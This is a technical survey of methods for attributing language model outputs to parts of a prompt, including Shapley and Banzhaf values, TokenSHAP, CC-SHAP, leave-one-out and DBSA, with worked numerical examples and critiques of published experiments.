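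The difference remains even if we evaluate every coalition. Subtracting these two averages weights all coalitions equally, whereas the Shapley formula weights all coalition sizes equally. The subtraction gives the Banzhaf value from game theory, which does not satisfy efficiency. For the restaurant review, the Banzhaf values are 0.21, −0.21 and 0.37, which sum to 0.37 instead of 0.40. The two methods give similar numbers here because there are only three features. With more features, medium-sized coalitions dominate the Banzhaf value, but each has little weight in the Shapley formula.

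TabSHAP then subtracts the lowest score from all the scores and rescales them to sum to 1. The three numbers above would become 0.42, 0 and 0.58. The staff sentence would appear to have no effect, although it was the only one that made "negative" less likely.

Both methods always include the coalitions that leave out one feature. If TokenSHAP uses only these, it gives the same ranking as leave-one-out. Horovicz and Goldshmidt report that accuracy improved beyond this once they sampled at least 40% of the possible coalitions. Sampling that many is feasible for short prompts, but for twenty tokens it would take about 419,000 queries.

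The TokenSHAP paper also tests whether the method gives low scores to irrelevant text. It inserts random words into prompts from an instruction dataset and compares the average importance of the original and inserted words. The gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when a language model rated the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so a gap of 0.017 suggests that noise or some feature of the setup accounts for a good part of the other two gaps. The paper reports no uncertainty for these gaps. Its abstract claims better alignment with human judgments, but neither of its experiments measures this.

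The TabSHAP experiments used an eight-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on an adult income dataset with 14 features and a heart disease dataset with 13. Chaudhary and colleagues limited each explanation to 800 coalitions, about 5% of all possible coalitions for the income data and 10% for the heart disease data. They read the class probabilities without sampling any text, so sampling randomness did not affect the results.

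They then deleted fields in order of importance and tracked the probability of the class the model originally predicted. This probability fell faster with TabSHAP's ranking than with a random order or a ranking from a separate tree-based model. The faster fall than with a random order suggests that TabSHAP's rankings contain real information about the model. The comparison with the tree-based model's ranking is less informative because that ranking explains a different classifier. The test also removes fields the same way TabSHAP does, which favors TabSHAP over a method that uses substitute values.

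### Comparing an answer with its explanation

Shapley attributions offer a way to check the explanations that language models write for their own answers. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduces CC-SHAP, a measure that compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

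An explanation contains many tokens, and each has its own probability. CC-SHAP computes a set of Shapley attributions for every generated token by masking parts of the input. It divides each set by the sum of its absolute values, so that a token with large attributions doesn't dominate, and then averages the sets separately for the answer and the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between the two averages, which ranges from −1 to 1. A high score means that the answer and explanation depend on the input in similar ways.

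Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 open models, all from 2023 or earlier, on five tasks with 100 examples each. The table shows average scores on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, when the model explained its answer after giving it.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2, 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral, 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 |
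| Falcon, 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Falcon, 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The chat versions scored higher in four of the five pairs, but none of the scores is far from zero. Sampling error could be part of the reason, since CC-SHAP samples only 2p + 1 coalitions for an input of p tokens, or 101 for a fifty-token prompt. Independent errors in the two sets of attributions would tend to pull their similarity toward zero, even if the model used the input in the same way both times.

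Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests three times on one task with seven of the models and found that CC-SHAP varied very little. This suggests that averages over 100 examples are stable, but errors in single examples can cancel in such an average. They claim only that the measure tests whether a model is self-consistent, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to reflect the model's actual reasoning. The measure takes about four minutes per example.

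### A financial test with a background sample

AlMarri and colleagues compared attributions with models' descriptions of their own behavior on three tasks: predicting bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of a financial licence. They used four open models with between three and nine billion parameters and explained 250 cases per task.

Their method needed a background sample because it replaced the values in a prompt instead of deleting them. To save computation, they summarised the data as five cluster averages and used only four random feature orders. For the loan task, with 21 features, they estimate 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 model calls per case. But they also state that each order uses about two evaluations per feature, which would bring the total to about 840. Deleting the values would make the five averages unnecessary and reduce either total to a fifth.

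Each model was asked for its own account of whether a feature would have a positive, negative or neutral effect on the prediction. The reply was compared with the correlation between that feature's values and attributions across the 250 cases. Random guesses would agree about a third of the time.

| Model | Agreement | Agreement when also asked for reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
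| Llama 3.2, 3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral, 7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |

These results suggest that the models described their own behavior poorly, but they give little information about any single case, because a feature can raise the prediction for one company and lower it for another, and the correlation combines both. The models were also weak predictors, and two of them did worse than chance at ranking licence holders by risk. The attributions were estimated from four feature orders, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the attributions.

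AlMarri and colleagues also compared the attributions with those of LightGBM, a standard tree-based model. The two sets of attributions matched on the direction of a feature's effect 55% to 60% of the time on average. Because they explain different models, the mismatches do not show that either explanation is wrong.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models usually generate text by drawing each token at random from the probabilities they compute. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. This randomness makes scores based on the generated text change from one run to the next, but it doesn't affect scores taken directly from the token probabilities.

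Naudot and colleagues examine which Shapley properties survive. Consider a prompt with two features, a and b:

$$\phi_a = \tfrac12\bigl[v(a) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(a,b) - v(b)\bigr]$$

$$\phi_b = \tfrac12\bigl[v(b) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(a,b) - v(a)\bigr]$$

The value v(a) appears with a plus sign in one formula and a minus sign in the other, so it cancels when we add the attributions, provided both formulas use the same number. If we query the model separately for each formula and get 0.6 for the first and 0.8 for the second, the sum is off by ½(0.6 − 0.8) = −0.1.

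Caching prevents this by storing the first score for each coalition and reusing it. Suppose v(∅) = 0.2, v(b) = 0.3 and v(a,b) = 0.9, and the prompt with only a scores 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability. The attributions should sum to 0.7.

| Scores used for v(a) | a | b | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate draws of 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cached draw of 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
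| Cached draw of 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Average of many draws, 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Caching restores the correct sum, but b gets twice as much credit with one draw as with the other. Averaging many draws gives the attributions of the model's expected output. Naudot and colleagues warn that repeated sampling does not restore efficiency, which is true if each formula uses its own set of draws. Storing one average per coalition and using it in every formula restores the correct sum and keeps the attributions from depending on a single draw.

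The analysis also covers leave-one-out and a sliding-window method. The sliding-window method computes Shapley values for a few neighboring features at a time while keeping all features outside the window present. The table shows which properties each method guarantees.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley, separate draws | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, cached draws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
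| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

The guarantees in the last two columns are weaker than they look because they apply only to the observed scores. A word gets zero credit if adding it never changes an observed score. But suppose a word has no effect on the model, and every prompt scores 0.6 or 0.8 at random. The cached score might be 0.6 without the word and 0.8 with it, so the word would get credit for a chance difference, an error that only averaging makes small.

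The sliding window fails efficiency because it always leaves at least one sentence in place and so never evaluates the stripped prompt, rather than because of randomness. With a window of two sentences, the restaurant review gets attributions of 0.12, −0.15 and 0.28, which sum to 0.25 instead of 0.40.

Naudot and colleagues asked gpt-4.1-mini to suggest a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, treating each symptom as a feature and setting the temperature to 0.2. They scored answers by embedding similarity and compared each faster method with the Shapley calculation that used separate draws. The cached Shapley version agreed with that calculation most consistently as the number of symptoms changed. Agreement fluctuated most for leave-one-out, with a window of three symptoms in between. Running time grew exponentially for both Shapley versions and roughly linearly for the other two methods.

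The standard of comparison was a noisy estimate from one random calculation, so these results measure agreement with that estimate rather than accuracy. Averaging attributions over many draws would have given a better standard. Naudot and colleagues also point out that caching can make the model seem less random than it is in use, since users see only one result. Showing the spread across several cached runs would correct this.

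Similarity scores have another source of randomness because they compare every other answer with the answer to the full prompt, which is itself a random draw. Averaging over coalitions does not remove this randomness. If the model sometimes diagnoses influenza and sometimes a cold, the symptoms that seem important may depend on which diagnosis it gave for the full prompt. Repeating the calculation with several full-prompt answers would reveal this.

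### Counting the queries

For M features, computing the Shapley formula takes M × 2ᴹ queries if every term uses separate draws, or 2ᴹ with caching. For the twelve words of the restaurant review, that is 49,152 queries without caching and 4,096 with it. Averaging 40 draws for every coalition raises the cached total to 163,840 queries, which would take almost two days at one query per second. A background sample of 100 prompts would raise the total to more than 16 million.

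Forty draws for every coalition may be more than necessary. Suppose each score varies independently with standard deviation σ. The standard error of a cached attribution with n draws per coalition is then

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{M^2}\sum_{s=0}^{M-1}\frac{1}{\binom{M-1}{s}}}$$

For M = 12, the standard error is 0.18σ with one draw per coalition and 0.03σ with 40. Even one draw is fairly accurate, because the errors from thousands of coalitions partly cancel. About 93% of the remaining variance comes from 26 prompts: the full prompt, the stripped prompt, the 12 with only one feature present, and the 12 with only one absent. Using 40 draws for each of these and one for each of the others takes 5,110 queries and gives a standard error of about 0.05σ.

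Longer prompts have too many coalitions to draw even one answer for each, so coalitions must be sampled. Sampling coalitions and the randomness of the answers then both add error to the attributions. Repeating the whole calculation with new coalitions and new answers measures their combined effect.

### Reference prompts for language models

Some methods for language models do compare a prompt with many others. XU-RS explains how uncertain a model is about its chosen answer to a multiple-choice medical question. The models it explains can assign probability to a group of answers without dividing it among them. In one of the paper's examples, a model assigns 0.1 to answer B, 0.1 to C, and 0.8 to the pair B and C. The probability of C could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and XU-RS explains the width of this range, 0.8.

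It does so with expected gradients, using other medical questions from the training data as references. Achara and colleagues used 256 reference prompts for one model and three sets of 1,024 for another. The attributions explain why the range for this answer is wider or narrower than the average range for the same answer letter across the references. A user may find this comparison hard to interpret, because answer C in one question is unrelated to answer C in another.

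Reference prompts also have no natural alignment with the prompt being explained. Every row of a table has the same columns, but the tenth word of one question does not correspond to the tenth word of another. Achara and colleagues cut or pad each reference to the length of the explained prompt and then blend the two position by position.

They checked the effect of such preparation on four pairs of artificial medical prompts, identical except that one prompt in each pair included a decisive test result. For each explanation, they used the prompt without the result as the only reference and aligned the matching text. In one pair, adding the test result narrowed the range by 0.479 when the model processed both prompts normally, but widened it by 0.003 when compared against the prepared reference. The attributions added up to this second figure, so checking the sum would not have revealed the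 problem. In the other three pairs, the preparation shifted the difference by 0.20 to 0.54.

Each of these tests used one reference, so the distortion came from forcing two texts into the same shape, not from averaging over a dataset. Deletion doesn't require matching shapes because it never combines two prompts.

There is better evidence that XU-RS finds tokens with some influence on the models. On 100 questions per model, Achara and colleagues replaced the numerical representation of the top-ranked token with zeros. This changed the width of the range more than zeroing a random token did, by 0.038 in one model and 0.045 in the other. This is evidence that the models are sensitive to that replacement, but not that the top-ranked tokens are medically relevant. The experiment also does not test whether using hundreds of references was better than using one.

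Gradient methods can also work without references. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) measure how much a tiny change to each token's numerical representation would affect the model's prediction. This takes a single backward pass, but the scores are not Shapley values and don't add up to a difference between two outputs. Both this method and XU-RS require access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send prompts and read answers can't use either.

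## Measuring sensitivity around a single prompt

A user without access to a model's internals can measure how the model responds to small changes in a prompt by editing one part at a time. This keeps each modified prompt close to the original.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out scores a feature by removing it from the full prompt and measuring the change in output:

$$\ell_i = v(F) - v(F \setminus \{i\})$$

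Leave-one-out measures what a feature contributes when it is added after all the others. This term has a weight of 1/M in the Shapley formula. Scoring M features takes M + 1 prompts. For the restaurant review, the table compares leave-one-out with the Shapley values and with the effect of adding each sentence to an empty review.

| Sentence | Added alone | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
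| food | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| staff | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| back | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The staff sentence lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.30 on its own but by only 0.06 in the full review, because the other two sentences already make "negative" almost certain. The leave-one-out scores sum to 0.52 instead of 0.40, so they do not divide the total among the sentences.

Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, reports all three numbers for each piece of a prompt that asks a language model to choose between two flights. The current version of the paper uses open-weight models from 2026. Removing one price or travel time from the full question changed the answer by several times that piece's Shapley value. The Shapley value is smaller because it also averages over prompts with most of the words missing, where a price on its own means little. Leave-one-out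 is therefore more informative about the prompt as written. It also needs far fewer prompts. The flight question has 49 pieces, so leave-one-out takes 50 prompts, while Mohammadi's Shapley estimates, from 1,000 random orders, take about 48,000.

If the model returns token probabilities, v can be the log-probability of its original response. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes this version for passages supplied with a question. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are needed to approximate every leave-one-out score at once, under an assumption about the model's stability.

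### Separating an effect from chance

Without token probabilities, the score must be computed from generated text, which varies even when the prompt stays the same. In *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024) replace one word of a system prompt at a time with an underscore and generate three answers to each version. They score every answer on a property such as its word count, then average the absolute differences in score between the original and masked versions.

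This average is above zero even for a word with no effect. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, such a word gets about 1.13σ on average. For example, if answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words, an irrelevant word would appear to change the length by about 56 words. A user therefore needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) proposes a test of whether changing a prompt affects a model's answers. The test collects several answers to the original prompt and several to the changed one, then compares the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between the original and new answers. If the change has no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike. The test applies to any change, such as a reworded question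 or an added instruction.

The first version shuffled the similarity scores between the two sets to estimate what chance would produce. However, the scores are not independent, because each answer appears in many of them. The later version, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), shuffles the answers instead and recomputes the similarities each time, which gives a valid test.

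One experiment added instructions such as "Act as a doctor" to a medical question. None of the four medical roles significantly changed the answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The four other roles, which included a comedian and a child, did so in five of eight tests across the two models. This is roughly what one would hope to find, but the paper marks significance without correcting for the number of tests, which it recommends doing elsewhere.

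### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, extend this approach to every word of a prompt. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), works as follows:

1. Ask a language model for a few near-synonyms of a word. For "confidential", the paper lists "private", "secret" and "classified".
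2. Make a new prompt for each substitute, leaving all the other words alone.
3. Collect 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to each new one.
4. Convert every answer into an embedding.
5. Compute the energy distance between the original answers and the answers to each new prompt.
6. Use a permutation test to find how often chance would produce a distance at least that large.
7. Average the distances and the p-values over the substitutes. If the word occurs more than once, average over its occurrences too.

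Write y for the n original answers, y′ for the m new ones, and D for the distance between two embeddings. The energy distance is

$$E = \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{a,b} D(y_a, y'_b) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{a,b} D(y_a, y_b) - \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{a,b} D(y'_a, y'_b)$$

The formula doubles the average distance between the groups and subtracts the average distance within each group. The paper's main text uses a similarity function in place of D, which would reverse the sign, but its code uses cosine distance.

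Suppose the model diagnoses influenza in 36 of its 40 original answers and a cold in the other 4. After a word changes, it diagnoses influenza 24 times and a cold 16 times. For simplicity, let D be 0 when two answers give the same diagnosis and 1 when they differ. The average distance is 0.42 between the groups, 0.18 within the original answers and 0.48 within the new ones, so E = 0.84 − 0.18 − 0.48 = 0.18.

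The permutation test pools the 80 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 40 and recomputes E. The code does this 500 times, and the p-value is the share of splits with an E at least as large as the observed one. In this example, about 0.4% of all possible splits have an E that large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the substitute had instead raised the number of influenza diagnoses from 24 to 36, E would again be 0.18, because it measures the size of a change but not its direction.

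### What the calls buy

A prompt with 50 different words and three substitutes for each takes

$$40 + 50 \times 3 \times 40 = 6{,}040$$

calls, if the 40 original answers serve for every comparison. The published algorithm draws new original answers for each substitute, which would raise the total to 12,000. At one call per second, 6,040 calls take about an hour and 40 minutes, and the embeddings are extra.

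The number of calls grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, so the method is manageable for prompts with too many coalitions to enumerate. But 6,040 calls would also cover about 118 random feature orders with one answer per prompt, enough for a rough Shapley estimate. Shapley sampling would use those calls to test different combinations of words, instead of collecting repeated answers to similar prompts as DBSA does.

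### Averaging p-values

An average of p-values is not a p-value. When a word has no effect, a p-value should fall below 0.05 about 5% of the time, but the average of three independent p-values would fall below 0.05 only about 0.06% of the time. The tests are independent in the published algorithm because it draws new original answers for each substitute. Reusing the same 40 original answers takes fewer model calls but makes the tests dependent, so the rate is unclear.

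Averaging p-values can also hide a real effect. If the three substitutes for a word have p-values of 0.002, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.33, even though the first substitute almost certainly changed the answers. The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues recommend in their paper on hypothesis testing, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Here, 0.002 becomes 0.006, which is still significant.

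The correction for multiple tests has to cover every word the user tests. Fifty words with three substitutes each make 150 tests, and if no word mattered, about seven or eight p-values would still fall below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.00033. The 500 random splits in the code are too few to estimate such a small p-value, but running several thousand requires no additional model calls.

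### The published examples

The first detailed example in the DBSA paper is a contract in which one company pays another $10 million to develop AI software. The method highlights "agreement", "California" and "AI software" but gives little weight to "product" and "governed". Rauba and colleagues conclude that this validates the model's behavior because the highlighted terms are legally important, but a plausible list of words is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. "California" has no real synonym, so a substitute may name a place with different laws.

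The second example is a patient record for a clinical support system. The method highlights the five words with the largest effects, but none of the effects is statistically significant. The paper presents this as confirmation that the model is stable and the highlighted words are appropriate. But without significant effects, the order of the top five may also be due to chance.

Failing to detect an effect is also weak evidence that the answers are stable. With 40 answers per prompt, a test at the 0.05 level would miss a change in one diagnosis's share from 50% to 70% more than half the time. The clinical prompt in the paper's appendix also already describes the symptoms as consistent with congestive heart failure, so changing one symptom may have little effect.

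The paper then compares the word rankings of seven models. It cites GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as an example of more closely aligned models, but their rank correlation in its table is only 0.14. The highest correlation is 0.44, between Mistral-7B and MagicPrompt, a small model for writing image-generation prompts. Rauba and colleagues attribute the low correlations to differences between the models, but noise in the rankings would also produce low correlations. Running the same model twice and correlating the two rankings would be a useful check.

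All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results provide little evidence about current ones. The method is easy to reuse, since it needs only generated answers and an embedding model.

### Do Shapley methods need a correct answer?

Shapley values can be used for open-ended answers. The formula needs one number for each coalition, and that number can be the similarity between the model's answer to the coalition and its answer to the full prompt. Rauba and colleagues therefore claim too much when they argue that attribution methods such as Shapley values suit only closed-ended tasks because they require standardised inputs and outputs, correct answers, or both. TokenSHAP already scored open-ended answers by similarity in 2024, although it does not use the Shapley weights. Naudot and colleagues do use these weights, on free-text diagnoses without an answer key.

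A more reasonable objection is that one random answer to the full prompt is a poor standard of comparison. DBSA avoids this by comparing groups of answers, and a Shapley method could do the same. It could use v(S) = −E(S), where E(S) is the energy distance between the answers to the full prompt and the answers to a prompt with only the features in S. The full prompt would then have a value of 0, and the attributions would sum to the distance between the full and stripped prompts. This would take 40 calls per coalition, but it would not require a correct answer or a fixed format.

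### When two sentences overlap

Testing one part at a time can miss how the parts work together. Suppose the question is when a shop closes, and v is 1 if the model answers "six" and 0 otherwise. If sentence a is "The shop closes at six" and sentence b is "Closing time is 6 p.m.", either sentence is enough for the model to answer "six". If a is instead "The shop closes two hours after the café" and b is "The café closes at four", the model needs both.

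| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v(none) | 0 | 0 |
| v(a) | 1 | 0 |
| v(b) | 1 | 0 |
| v(a, b) | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out for a and b | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values of a and b | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Effect of a or b added alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

As with "1 OR 1" and the product 10ab, leave-one-out misses the joint effect in the first prompt and counts it twice in the second. The Shapley values sum to 1 and are the same for both prompts, so a user cannot tell from them whether the sentences repeat each other or depend on each other. Reporting the leave-one-out scores alongside the Shapley values shows the difference.

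Researchers disagree about whether a repeated sentence should get credit. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) considers two identical models, either of which is sufficient, and treats their Shapley values of 1/2 as a failure to detect redundancy. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that text should get credit only for what the model cannot recover from the rest of the prompt. This rule suits someone who wants to cut one sentence from a prompt, but a user who deleted every sentence that scored zero would delete both statements of the closing time.

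Partial overlap causes a similar problem. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three agents have estimated Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out values of 0, 8 and 0. These figures would fit if the first agent contributed 6 alone, the second contributed 14 alone, and the two together still contributed 14. Leave-one-out then credits neither agent with a share of the 6 they have in common.

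Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens with long documents. They took questions whose answers appeared in more than one place, kept those that each model answered correctly, and then masked either the location marked in the benchmark or every location they had found.

| Model | Questions | Still correct with one location masked | Still correct with all masked |
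| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

About a fifth of the test questions from one benchmark had an exact copy of a required fact outside the marked location. For 41% to 56% of questions with repeated facts, masking one location would suggest that the answer did not depend on the fact, while masking every copy shows that it did. The samples are small, and a language model found the copies, although two people checked a subset.

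Redundancy can also lead to a wrong conclusion about where an answer came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* labels an answer as coming from the model's memory if no passage has a positive leave-one-out score. If two passages are identical, removing either one may leave the response's probability unchanged, so the rule could attribute the answer to memory even when it came from those passages.

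One remedy is to remove related parts together. Hackmann and colleagues suggest starting with whole sections and then testing paragraphs, sentences and words within the sections that matter. In their tests, the whole instruction "Respond in the form of a long story" usually changed GPT-3.5's answer length more than masking any one of its words did. This would happen if "long" and "story" each still lengthen the answer when the other is missing. However, testing every possible group of words would require the exponential number of prompts that leave-one-out avoids.

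### A substitute is also a reference

DBSA needs references but no dataset. Each substitute replaces a word, just as a reference value replaces a feature's value in a table. If a word has three synonyms, DBSA averages over them, so they are in effect a background sample of three. The main difference from a marginal attribution is that DBSA changes one word at a time and keeps the rest of the prompt.

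The choice of substitutes can change the result. For a prompt about insider trading, the paper's list of close alternatives to "trading" includes "market manipulation", which is a different offence. Its alternatives to "accused" include "charged" and "indicted", which may describe later stages of a case. A high score for either word might mean the model is sensitive to small changes in wording, or only that a substitute changed the facts.

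To account for this, the paper's formal definition divides the change in the answers by the size of the change in the word. The paper's algorithm leaves out that division, so a word with no close synonym can get a high score because its substitutes are further away.

Near-synonyms are also the wrong references for many questions. The clinical prompt describes a 45-year-old male. Replacing "male" with "man" tests whether the model responds to the wording, while replacing it with "female" tests whether the patient's sex affects the answer. An auditor looking for bias needs the second replacement, even though it changes the prompt more.

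### Sensitivity is not credit

Even with well-chosen synonyms, DBSA measures sensitivity, which is how much the answers change when a word changes slightly. A Shapley attribution instead measures how much the word's presence contributes compared with its absence. In "The food was not good", replacing "not" with "never" hardly changes the meaning, so "not" may have a sensitivity near zero. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning, so its Shapley attribution may be large.

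The opposite can also happen. Mohammadi inserted four invisible characters after the flight question, and one model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531, enough to change its more likely choice. The original prompt did not contain these characters, so no attribution for that prompt could include them, even though the model was sensitive to them.

An effect measured around one prompt may also disappear when the wording changes. Adding "only" before the cheaper price raised the same model's probability of choosing that flight under the original wording. Mohammadi then tested the addition in all 1,024 combinations of ten small changes to wording and formatting. It raised the probability in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248.
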